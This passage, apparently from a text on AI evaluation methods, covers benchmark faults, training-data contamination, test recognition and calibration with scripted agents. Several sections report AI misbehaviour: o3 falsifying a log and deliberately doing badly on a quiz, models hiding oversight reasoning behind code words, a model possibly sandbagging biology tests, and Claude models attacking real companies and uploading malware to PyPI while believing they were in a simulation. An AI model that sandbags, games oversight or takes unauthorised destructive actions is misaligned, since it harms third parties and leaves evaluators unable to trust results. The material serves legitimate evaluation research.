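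Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 altered tasks and removed those that all or most of their baseline models solved, leaving 10,030 after some rebalancing. This filtering should make the final set harder than a random sample, although for OpenVLA-OFT no category's score changed by more than about five points. None of four reference models solved any task in the hardest of the five difficulty levels, so those tasks might be impossible.

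Later results on *LIBERO-Plus* suggest that few of its tasks are impossible, at least in some categories. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% success with altered starting poses, and *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 97.6% under altered lighting. So impossible starting poses explain very little of OpenVLA-OFT's fall from 97.1% to 37.2%. *LIBERO-Plus* is still harder than LIBERO for recent models. *MachEmbodied-U0* scores 99.0% on LIBERO and 82.5% on *LIBERO-Plus*.

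A model can also get a respectable overall score without understanding language. *MINERVA* (2026) describes tiny models that score about 95% on LIBERO and between 46.0% and 55.7% on *LIBERO-Plus*. Their *LIBERO-Plus* scores are higher than those of four of the much larger models that Fei and colleagues tested. The tiny models have no language component and receive the original task's number in place of each reworded instruction, so the reworded-instruction category doesn't test their understanding of language.

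Researchers can handle doubtful records by scoring them both ways. *RoboSeed* (2026) found duplicate records for 101 altered tasks, three of which were marked as both a success and a failure. Counting those three as successes rather than failures raised the overall success rate only from 80.01% to 80.04%.

Fei and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes. This is far more data than an inoculation uses, but the result needs the same care. Success with new camera positions rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, so the model could learn to handle them. Success with new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%, but the training runs contained no new starting poses, so the small gain doesn't show a limit of the model. Fei and colleagues had produced the runs by replaying recorded movements in altered scenes and keeping those that worked, and a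 recorded movement usually fails if the arm starts somewhere else.

Finally, the test procedure itself can lower the score. Chen and colleagues tested seven models under 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths. Success rates fell from 79–97% without disturbance to 40–63% on average with it. But the mildest disturbances lowered scores much more than one would expect. Saving the camera images as high-quality JPEG files, a barely visible change, lowered GR00T's score from 95% to 61.5%. Another model, π0.5, scored 97% without disturbance but between 60.5% and 76% under each of the 22 disturbances at its mildest strength. It scored 75.5% with one extra object in the scene, but 93% with five.

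Slight blur, a few typing errors and a small change in lighting are unlikely to each lower the score by about the same amount independently. Much of the loss may come from something the disturbed runs have in common, such as a difference in how the software runs them. Running the disturbance code with its strength set to zero would test this, but Chen and colleagues don't report doing so. If π0.5 also scored 75% in that run, the disturbances themselves would not be the cause of most of the loss seen in the mild runs.

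Jiang and colleagues ran a comparable check on another robot benchmark, CALVIN, where a model has to complete up to five tasks in a row. When they drew new starting positions for the blocks from the range used in training, one model's average fell from 4.17 completed tasks to 3.14. When they changed only the task sequences, drawing new ones from the official generator, no tested model's average changed by more than 0.11, so new sequences alone explain little of the earlier drop. The new positions may be harder than the official ones, or the model may have overfitted to the official ones.

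## Situations the agent has seen before or recognises as a test

Whether a situation is new depends on what the agent met in training, so the same test can be a real shift for only some agents. In the lava world, a moved bridge is new to an agent that has practised only on the original map. But a language model may have read the paper and the code, both public since 2017, and could in principle know all three maps. The evaluator therefore has to compare the test with the agent's own training data, which for a large model may include much of the web.

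### ImageNet-C and LAION-C

ImageNet-C is a set of ImageNet photographs with added blur, noise, JPEG compression and similar distortions. It was a fair test for classifiers trained only on clean ImageNet pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that it is no longer fair for models trained on huge web collections such as LAION-400M, because the web is full of blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures. When they searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's distortions, they easily found matching images. A high score on ImageNet-C could mean that a model copes with unfamiliar distortions or that it saw these distortions in training.

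Li, Klein and colleagues built LAION-C, a replacement for ImageNet-C, from six artificial distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web. They applied each distortion at five strengths to 273 photographs in each of 16 broad categories, producing more than 130,000 images, and tested 58 models. Most models scored about equally well on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C, but their scores on LAION-C varied widely.

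Poor scores would mean little if the distortions had destroyed the pictures. To check, the researchers fine-tuned one large model on more than 336,000 distorted training images.

| Distortion | Effect on the picture | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small pictures of similar colour replace its parts | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | Bent vertical line segments replace it | 51.2% | 93.6% |
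| Glitched | Segments and colour channels shift out of place | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightness changes from square to square | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | Overlapping shapes cover parts of it | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | Patches of other images cover parts of it | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The pictures therefore keep enough information for most answers. But the researchers set the top strength of each distortion so that either people or a standard model could only guess, so a low average is partly by design. They also tested 19 people in a laboratory. The best models clearly beat the best person on stickers, shapes and the checkerboard, while people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines.

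The evidence that LAION-C is new to these models is less direct. FID measures the distance between two image collections by comparing the features that a neural network extracts from them. It was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. Like a two-sample test, this shows that the collections differ overall, but LAION could still contain some images like those in LAION-C. Li, Klein and colleagues also count the models' lower accuracy as a sign of novelty. This is weaker evidence, since a very dark photograph can be hard to classify even when models have seen many like it. It is also circular if someone then cites the same low accuracy to show that models handle new images badly.

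A test's distortions can also stop being new to the models it evaluates. Researchers have already found that some training methods did well on ImageNet-C only because they used similar distortions. Li, Klein and colleagues ask others not to train on LAION-C, but anyone can download it, and copies may end up in future training data scraped from the web.

### SWE-bench Verified

A coding agent's training data may contain the answers to test problems as well as the problems themselves. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from 12 public Python projects. The agent receives a description of a problem and the code from before the developers fixed it, and hidden tests check the agent's change. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidates and removed the faulty ones. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

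OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, which distort the score in opposite directions. First, faulty tests make agents look worse. OpenAI's engineers re-examined 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name missing from the problem description. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description left out.

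The second reason is that prior exposure makes agents look better, and the faulty problems help reveal it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

About 82 of the 500 problems (16.4%) were faulty. If nobody could solve these without inside knowledge, an agent with no memory of the fixes could score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room for real improvement. The true ceiling may be lower, because the engineers didn't re-examine the problems that o3 solved reliably.

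OpenAI looked for exposure more widely by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the correct fix, so a second model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models being questioned reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini did this for one problem when given only the problem's identification number.

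OpenAI reports that models are more likely to solve problems they have seen in training, but doesn't estimate how many points this adds to their scores. A company could delete every benchmark file from its training data and still leave many of the answers in, because once Django's developers fix a bug, later copies of Django normally contain the corrected line.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where its questioning of models found fewer and milder signs of exposure and did not elicit a complete fix. A later OpenAI audit estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken, so the benchmark was not a sound test despite its low exposure.

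### Inferring exposure from a model's behaviour

Outsiders usually can't search a company's training data, so researchers have developed statistical methods to look for traces of exposure in the model itself. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three of these methods, mostly on models whose training data they knew.

- LLM Dataset Inference compares how well the model predicts the suspect texts with how well it predicts similar texts that it has never seen. If it predicts the suspect texts significantly better, the method reports exposure.
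- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference does without unseen texts. A second model writes imitations of the suspect texts to compare them with.
- CoDeC shows the model another example from the same dataset before each text. This usually helps with unfamiliar data, so if it often makes the predictions worse, the method reports exposure.

The first method works only if the two sets of texts are alike in everything except exposure. Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model was trained on the training split of a set of exam questions, using the test split for comparison. The model has seen neither split, but the training questions are slightly easier to predict, with an average error of 2.0 compared with 2.1 and a standard deviation of 0.8 in each split. With 1,000 questions per split, the standard error of the difference is 0.8 × √(2/1,000) ≈ 0.036. The gap is 2.8 times as large, which gives a p-value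 of about 0.003, so the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the model had seen the training questions. With more questions and the same gap, the p-value would be even smaller.

Zarzecki and colleagues seem to have found this in practice. The OLMo 2 models had trained on the training split of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but not on the training splits of two other benchmarks, MMLU and DROP. LLM Dataset Inference reported exposure for all three training splits at all three model sizes, and it never flagged a test split. Although 12 of its 18 verdicts were correct, its sensitivity and false-alarm rate on training splits were both 100%, because it flagged all three cases with exposure and all six without it. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the splits differ in difficulty, style or construction.

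| Method | Correct verdicts on closely matched splits | On benchmark splits with OLMo 2 | On medical and Polish training sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 28 of 32 | 12 of 18 | 65 of 94 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 12 of 32 | 13 of 15 | not run |
| CoDeC | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 | 46 of 94 |

Overall, 201 of 335 verdicts (60%) were correct. Some of the higher scores depend heavily on the mix of exposed and unexposed splits. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference got 13 of 15 right with OLMo 2, but most of those splits were unexposed and it reported exposure only once. CoDeC reported exposure for all the closely matched splits and was right about half of them.

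Post-Hoc Dataset Inference failed on the matched splits because its imitations were so poor that a classifier could easily tell them from real text without using the audited model. When Zarzecki and colleagues substituted imitations from a generator trained on far more data, correct verdicts rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. Few benchmarks contain enough text to train such a generator.

A negative control would help identify the false alarms. If a model that was definitely not trained on either split also predicts the training questions better by 0.1, the gap comes from the questions. Comparing several models on the same splits works similarly. Zarzecki and colleagues found that LLM Dataset Inference flagged the Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 families on GSM8K but not Gemma 3. Every family was tested on the same splits, so a difference between the splits can't be the whole explanation, although it may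 affect some families more than others. The companies haven't disclosed enough of their training data to settle the matter.

### When the agent recognises the test

An agent can also recognise a situation as a test even if the situation is entirely new to it. If recognising the test changes its behaviour, the test measures how it behaves when it believes someone is testing it.

Let *q* be the share of cases in which the agent recognises a test, *f*₁ its failure rate in those cases and *f*₀ its failure rate in the others. As with the slippery floor, the overall failure rate is an average of the two, weighted by how often each case occurs. In a hypothetical example, an agent fails 1% of the time when it thinks it is in a test and 10% of the time otherwise. It suspects a test in 60% of test cases but only 1% of real ones. The test then shows a failure rate of 4.6%, while the rate in real use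 is 9.9%. If the two failure rates don't depend on the setting in any other way, the gap equals

(*q* in tests − *q* in real use) × (*f*₀ − *f*₁).

Recognition distorts the result only if the agent sometimes recognises tests and behaves differently when it does. Evaluators have to measure separately how often it recognises tests and how much this changes its behaviour.

### Measuring recognition

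One way to measure recognition is to show a model transcripts from tests and real use, and ask which is which. The evaluator has to count the real transcripts the model mistakes for tests as well as the tests it recognises. This measures whether the model can tell them apart when asked, but it may not do so unprompted in the middle of a task.

Another way to check whether a model recognises a test is to count how often it says so. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* (2025) reports that the Anthropic model said it suspected a test or refused to answer about 13% of the time, much more often than earlier models. In a simulated attempt to make it agree with someone's politics, it replied that it thought it was being tested.

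Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can search it for remarks about tests. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) did this for versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its abilities. Some of their tests were of alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. On these, the share of runs in which o3 mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% during training. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero. The training included no alignment tests, so practice on them can't explain the increase.

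A search for a few obvious words would have missed much of this. The model came to use "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever or whatever might check its work, and "Redwood", the name of a safety research group, for almost anything to do with evaluation. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read many transcripts to notice these uses. They also found it hard to tell whether the model's reasoning was about a test or training, because it used the two words almost interchangeably. So they counted a broader category, metagaming, which covers any reasoning about grading or oversight outside the task's story.

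For comparison with real use, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, and in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's own work with its coding agent Codex. The released version of o3 did it in 58.3% of runs of an alignment test that gives the model an impossible programming task. The figures come from different models and count different units, but the gap is still very large. Recognition doesn't explain all of it, because an impossible task also gives a model more reason to consider how someone will check its work.

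Evaluators can make tests more realistic by building them from real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex. In it, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, so some of the difference could come from misbehaviour that was harder to detect. An evaluator could check how realistic such a simulation is by searching both the original and simulated conversations for signs that the model suspects a test, using the same method for each.

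Signs of evaluation awareness have continued to increase, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reports more of them in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that the new model recognised some biology tests and did less than its best on them. The evidence for this is thin, because the model's scores on one group of OpenAI's biology tests fell only slightly and an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements.

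### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can say it suspects a test and still behave as it otherwise would. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI uses "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how it is graded, but calls it "oversight gaming" only if the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result.

The evidence from o3 is mixed. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, the model fills in a private survey about its aims and then has to give a copy to a safety board. Over the course of training, it reasoned more and more about who might be checking, while the rate at which it misbehaved ended close to where it had started. Two other tests changed considerably between the end of this training and the released model:

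| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately doing badly on a quiz | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

Misbehaviour fell in the first test and rose in the second, the opposite of what we would expect, other things being equal, if suspicion simply made the model behave better. But OpenAI had also given the model alignment training in between. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about oversight in the log test or only stopped writing about it.

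The quiz, in which the model is openly told that it is being evaluated, also shows that how often a model talks about evaluation depends on what is at stake. Such talk increased a great deal over training when a high score would block the model's release, but did not increase when a low score would block it.

Directly changing a model's recognition that it is being tested gives better evidence than counting its remarks about being tested. Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represented ideas such as "fake or suspicious content". Transformer reported that the model then voiced suspicion much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, so recognition had improved some of its test results. The model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognition accounted for only part of its better scores. Suppressing internal activity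 can disturb a model in other ways, so the check also needs a run that suppresses unrelated patterns by the same amount.

### Tests that turned out to be real

An agent can also mistake a real system for part of a test. In 2026 Anthropic found that several Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's computer. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic reported three incidents in July, after reviewing 141,006 runs, and later found a fourth.

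In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install packages. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked a password or key, which the model used to get into a security company's database. The model wrote throughout that it was in a simulation.

In July, Anthropic took such remarks at face value and said that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. Anthropic withdrew this claim in its September 2026 assessment. The researchers had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result in isolation from the rest of the run and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies said yes for 79% of the results. During the run, the model had clearly identified incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1%. An evaluator who relied on the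 79% figure would have greatly overestimated how readily the model acknowledged this while working.

The researchers then restarted the run from just before the model committed to the upload, and changed the evidence it saw. With clearer signs of a real system, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of restarts, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time either way.

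However, when the researchers added a line stating that the computer was on the public internet, the model never continued the upload by its original route, though in 22% of restarts it looked for a simulated way to do it. The plain statement thus had a very different effect from the ambiguous signs. The restarts were also limited because they began with the model's earlier actions already on the record, and the model tended to carry on with whatever it was doing.

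An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, decided that it was a complete replica, and stopped its attack when it discovered the mistake. In most restarts it continued the attack, so stopping may have been luck. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It was much less likely to continue when there were signs that nobody had authorised the attack. A test of whether this model can tell real systems from simulated ones would have missed the problem.

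Anthropic later rebuilt the Mythos 5 situation as a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time. The 30% figure could therefore overstate how often they would act this way on a real network. It could also be accurate, if they would mistake a real network for a simulation as Mythos 5 did.

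## Calibrating the test with simulated and scripted agents

Nobody knows how often Anthropic's newer models would act harmfully on a real network, so their test results can't be checked against the true rate. With a reference agent, the evaluator knows beforehand what score the test should give. If the agent gets a different score, either the test is faulty or the evaluator has described the agent wrongly, and examining the runs can usually show which.

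### The procedure

1. Write down each reference agent's profile: what it can do, what it can't do, and whether it has the target failure.
2. Predict its score on each group of levels before running it, with a range if chance plays a part.
3. Run it with the same settings as any other agent, and have someone who doesn't know its profile interpret the scores.
4. Compare the scores with the predictions, and look for the cause of every mismatch.

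The person in step 3 works blind because someone who knows that an agent always heads for the corner tends to interpret ambiguous results as showing that behavior. Giving the reference agents neutral names and mixing them with ordinary ones helps maintain the blinding.

The scores can come from a simulation or a scripted policy. In a simulation, a computer draws a pass or a fail for each level according to the profile, without running an agent in the environment. This checks only the scoring model, the procedure that turns scores into a conclusion about the agent. A scripted policy is a short program that chooses actions in the environment. Its score also depends on whether the levels are solvable, whether the agent can see what it needs, and whether rewards arrive when they should.

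As with the lava-world planner, a script can show whether the trained agents can see what they need only if it uses the same observations they do. In the yellow gem experiment, a script that had to find the line in the shrunken picture would have exposed the levels where the line was no longer visible.

### Four scripted maze agents

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a mouse in a maze goes for the cheese or for the top right corner, where the cheese always was in training. The test has 100 levels with the cheese in the corner and 100 with the cheese elsewhere. An episode ends when the mouse reaches either the cheese or the corner, or when time runs out. The evaluator writes four scripts:

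- The cheese-seeker takes the shortest path to the cheese.
- The corner-seeker takes the shortest path to the corner.
- The clumsy cheese-seeker does the same as the cheese-seeker, except that in 10% of episodes it freezes at the start.
- The motionless agent never moves.

The table gives the number of levels in which each agent gets the cheese, in this invented example.

| Agent | Corner levels, predicted | Corner levels, observed | Other levels, predicted | Other levels, observed |
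|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese-seeker | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 |
| Corner-seeker | 100 | 100 | 0 | 15 |
| Clumsy cheese-seeker | 90 | 91 | 90 | 83 |
| Motionless agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The corner levels work as intended, but the other levels have several faults. The cheese-seeker fails in eight of them because walls surround the cheese. The motionless agent succeeds in four because the level generator put the cheese on the mouse's starting square. The corner-seeker also gets the cheese in those four, and in 11 more where the cheese lies on its path to the corner. The invisible-coin test in CoinRun measured the same kind of accidental success.

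The clumsy cheese-seeker gets the cheese in the four levels where it starts on it, and should get it in 90% of the other 88 solvable levels. That makes about 83 in total, so its score of 83 doesn't point to any further fault. But the faults already found matter, because an evaluator who had planned to flag any agent that got the cheese in less than 85% of these levels would have flagged one that always seeks it. Removing the eight impossible levels and the 15 uninformative ones leaves 77. On those, the clumsy agent should average 90% and the corner-seeker should score zero.

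Simulated records would have revealed none of these faults, because the computer would have generated those records from the level descriptions. In the descriptions, all 100 levels had cheese that the mouse could reach and that was off its route to the corner.

### Agents that do nothing useful

The motionless agent is a trivial agent, meaning one that can't have the ability the test measures. Others act at random or give the same answer every time. They take minutes to write, and any success they have comes from luck or from a fault in the tasks or the scoring.

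*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a scoring flaw in τ-bench, which tests how well language-model agents handle customers' requests. In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. The agent is supposed to recognise this and refuse. For these tasks, the scoring program counts a success if the database is unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes all of them. That agent scores 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scores 35%.

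Reporting possible and impossible tasks separately would help correct for this, since the do-nothing agent would then get 100% on the impossible tasks and 0% on the possible ones. The scorer could also check whether the agent told the customer that the change was not allowed. Subtracting 38 points from every agent's score would be wrong, because real agents don't get those points automatically. An agent that tries to help may fail an impossible task by making a change it should have refused.

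Each trivial agent reveals only certain faults. In a few other τ-bench tasks, the scorer checks whether a piece of text appears anywhere in the agent's reply. An agent that replies with the whole database passes these tasks, which make up 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks. The do-nothing agent would not have revealed this fault. Zhu and colleagues also found that the language model used as a judge in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, accepted an empty reply when the correct answer was "N/A".

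A script can also be written to solve every task, and any task it fails must be broken or wrongly scored. In OSWorld, which tests agents that operate a computer, 13 of the 46 tasks for the Chrome browser had stopped working because real websites had changed. This lowered one leading agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. Rerunning known solutions before each evaluation would catch such failures. Zhu and colleagues recommend both an automatic solver and published scores for trivial agents. Three of the ten benchmarks they examined, SWE-Lancer, BIRD and Cybench, did not report scores for any trivial agent.

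In the lava world, an agent that always moves right would get the best possible return on one of the two test maps. Its average return over both maps would be −4, slightly better than that from replaying the training route.

### Measurement layouts

An evaluator can compare scores by eye when there is one target failure and only a few scripted agents. This is harder when each task draws on several abilities. An agent that fails to fetch a reward from behind a wall may have forgotten where the reward was, not registered that it still existed, or been unable to climb the ramp to reach it.

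*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) introduces measurement layouts to separate such explanations. A measurement layout is a statistical model for inferring an agent's profile from its results and the demands of each task. The profile consists of abilities, biases such as a preference for turning right, and a noise level for unexplained variation. Formulas called linking functions give the chance of success for any combination of profile and demands.

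They first applied the method to 68 entrants in the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest in which agents look for rewards in a three-dimensional arena. For 69 simple tasks, the linking functions were

navigation = σ[*N* − *d*(1 + *b*/2) + *rx*],

vision = σ(*V* − *s*),

chance of success = (1 − *n*) × navigation × vision + *nν*.

Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at *z* = 0. The profile consists of navigation ability *N*, visual ability *V*, right-hand bias *r* and noise level *n*. The demands are the reward's distance *d*, its smallness *s* and its position, which is described by *b* and *x*. The value of *b* is 0 if the reward starts in front of the agent, ½ if it starts to the side and 1 if it starts behind. The value of *x* is −1 if the reward is on the left, 0 if it is in the centre and 1 if it is on the right. The constant *ν* depends on the agent's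 average performance.

For an agent with *N* = 3 and no bias, the navigation value is σ(1) = 73% when a reward is two units straight ahead and σ(0) = 50% when the same reward is behind the agent. The formula multiplies navigation by vision because neither can make up for the other. For example, being able to walk to the reward doesn't help an agent that can't see it.

To infer an agent's profile, a computer tries many profiles and keeps each in proportion to how well it accounts for the agent's successes and failures. This gives an average and a spread for every ability. A single failure is ambiguous, but if the agent does well on other tasks with long distances and badly on other tasks with small rewards, poor vision becomes the more likely explanation. According to *Beyond the high score* (2025), this method differs from item response theory, a standard method in educational testing, in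 that the evaluator supplies the demands instead of estimating them. One agent's results are therefore enough to infer its profile.

The linking functions are assumptions and can be wrong. Taken literally, the formulas above give even an agent with the highest possible visual ability (*V* = 1.9) no more than about a 50% chance of getting the smallest reward (*s* = 1.9). But the contest's winner succeeded in 99% of the tasks. Simulating a perfect agent and comparing its record with the layout's predictions would reveal this problem.

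Nobody knows the contestants' true abilities, so their inferred profiles are hard to check. For example, the entrants Thursday and MadStorks succeeded in 30% and 28% of the tasks. Burden and colleagues infer that Thursday navigated better but that a strong bias to the right cancelled this advantage. The estimated biases are 1.14 and 0.19, each with a standard deviation of nearly 0.8, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

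### Thirty agents with known profiles

To test the method on agents with known abilities, Burden and colleagues split into two teams. Team A invented 30 agents, wrote a rule for each, and used the rules to generate a pass or fail on every task. Team B built the measurement layout and inferred the agents' profiles without knowing the rules. Both teams were familiar with the tasks and the abilities that the tasks combine.

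The test was for object permanence, the understanding that an object still exists when it is out of sight. Of its 2,188 tasks, 586 required object permanence. These included 359 cup tasks, in which a reward drops behind one of several barriers and the agent has to choose the right ramp, and 191 grid tasks, in which rewards are hidden in one of up to 12 holes. The other 36 were chick tasks, adapted from an experiment with day-old chicks. In these, a reward rolls away, the lights go out, and by the time they come back on, the reward is behind a barrier. The remaining 1,602 tasks were controls that tested skills such as navigation and avoiding lava.

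| Kind of agent | Number | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5 | Passes every task with probability 0.5 |
| Achilles heel | 11 | Passes 95% of tasks, but only 10% of those with lava |
| Context-specific | 12 | Passes navigation tasks and cup tasks, fails the rest |
| Fraudster | 2 | Lacks object permanence and goes to where it last saw the reward |

Team B described about 75% of the agents correctly. This figure is rough because it relies on judgements of how well each description matched, coded by colour from green to red. Team B recognised all five reference agents and most of the agents with an Achilles heel. The layout gave the agent in the table that fails with lava a lava ability of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

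Burden and colleagues also measured the typical error in their estimates of each ability. They put the true and inferred values on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated the root-mean-square difference between them, first for all 30 agents and then for the 13 whose rules used only features that Team B had included in its layout.

| Ability | All 30 agents | The 13 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.28 | 0.13 |
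| Navigation on flat ground | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Vision | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Lava | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Platforms | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Ramps | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Memory | 0.15 | 0.16 |

For comparison, guessing 0.5 every time would give an error of 0.29 if the true abilities were spread evenly over the scale, and 0.5 if they were all at its ends. The error for object permanence, the ability the test was about, falls by more than half among the 13 agents, but the error for vision rises and the error for ramps is still large. With only 13 agents, a single vision estimate that was off by 0.87 would be enough to produce the whole vision error of 0.24.

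The other 17 agents were harder because Team A had given some of them flaws that Team B hadn't thought of. One agent usually failed when a barrier was bright green. Team B's layout didn't include colour, and the team concluded that the agent had a slight weakness with lava. Real agents can also have unanticipated flaws, so the results for all 30 are probably a better guide to how the method would do in practice.

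Burden and colleagues simulated the records of all 30 agents because building real agents with such specific abilities would have been extremely difficult. No agent moved through the arena, so every result would have been the same even if one of the ramps had been too steep for any agent to climb.

### Agent 23 and the platforms

Agent 23 had object permanence only when cups were involved, so it passed the navigation tasks and all the cup tasks but failed everything else. Team B's layout included platforms but not the type of task. The cup tasks are the only object-permanence tasks without platforms, so the agent failed wherever there was a platform. Team B concluded that the agent had weak object permanence and trouble with platforms. Burden and colleagues consider this a reasonable reading of the data, and it is hard to see how Team B could have done better with these tasks.

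This wrong explanation still predicted the agent's behaviour almost perfectly. The researchers set aside 20% of the tasks and scored the layout's predictions on them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail). Perfect predictions score 0, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. For agent 23, the layout's predictions scored 0.012, whereas predicting the agent's average success rate for every task scored 0.250.

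The held-out tasks came from the same collection, so platforms and task type were correlated there too. The agent should pass a cup task with a platform, but the prediction would be wrong. A few tasks like that, or some grid tasks without platforms, would have separated the two explanations. The layout predicted results better than the average success rate for 21 of the 30 agents, equally well for four and worse for five. Those figures support using the layout to predict results on similar tasks. They are much weaker evidence that the layout identifies the right cause of a failure, which a shift test needs if its conclusion is to hold in new conditions.

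### The fraudsters

The two fraudster agents go to where they last saw the reward. This works in every task except some of the chick tasks, where it leads them into lava. One passed 99% of all tasks and the other 94%. The layout's estimate of object permanence was the same for both as for the agent that passed everything, and Team B concluded that both had object permanence.

These were the most important positive controls. Team B did recognise that two agents lacked object permanence, but those agents failed at least 90% of all tasks, so any test would have revealed it.

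The chick tasks are only 36 of the 2,188 tasks (1.6%), so failing them hardly affects an agent's overall record. Adding more tasks in which the last-seen strategy works would not help. Burden and colleagues suggest giving the chick tasks much more weight when an agent does well on everything else. Reporting them separately would have a similar effect. If the last-seen strategy fails in 20 of the 36, the less reliable fraudster, which passes such tasks 25% of the time, would pass about five of them. A sound agent with a 95% success rate would pass about 19.

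The evaluator has to think of the substitute strategy first to know which 20 tasks to look at. They can then write a last-seen script and run it on all the tasks to find where it fails. If it fails nowhere, the test can't detect the strategy.

### Simulating and scoring with the same model

Simulated agents are a weak check if they come from the same model that scores them. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) used a measurement layout to estimate eight abilities of language models, such as planning and social understanding. They estimated these from results on 19,535 benchmark questions, each rated for how much of each ability it demands. To check the method, they drew 20 artificial agents from the layout's starting distribution of profiles, simulated their answers, and tried to recover the profiles.

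The method recovered each agent's strengths and weaknesses relative to its own average well, with a correlation of 0.92 between the true and inferred values. But the correlation for the agents' overall level was only 0.12 when the model had a separate constant for each agent. The chance of success in this model depends on a constant plus the agent's abilities minus the question's demands. Adding 1 to every ability and subtracting 1 from the constant leaves all the predictions the same, so the data can't determine the overall level. When all agents shared one constant, the correlation for overall level rose to 0.98.

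This mattered because the study was meant to judge which AI system suits which job. The method ranked a pair of agents correctly 53% of the time with separate constants, which is about chance, and 90% of the time with a shared constant. Even though the simulation used the model's own assumptions, it revealed a serious fault before anyone had relied on the results.

A good result in such a simulation is much less informative. Prunty and colleagues also had to choose how abilities combine when a question demands several. Suppose an agent exceeds a question's demand on one ability by 3 and falls short on another by 1. If a surplus in one ability can offset a shortfall in another, the model averages the two to get 1, and the chance of success is σ(1) = 73%, with the constant at zero. If only the ability that falls short counts, the chance is σ(−1) = 27%. Prunty and colleagues chose a rule in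 between, which gives 42%.

Prunty and colleagues chose their rule partly because it made the profiles easier to recover. With averaging, the correlation for the worst-recovered ability was 0.61, compared with 0.76 for the rule they adopted. But each time, they simulated and scored the answers with the same rule, so the comparison shows which rule would be most convenient if it were true, not which one describes real language models. They acknowledge that the analysis establishes only "internal recoverability".

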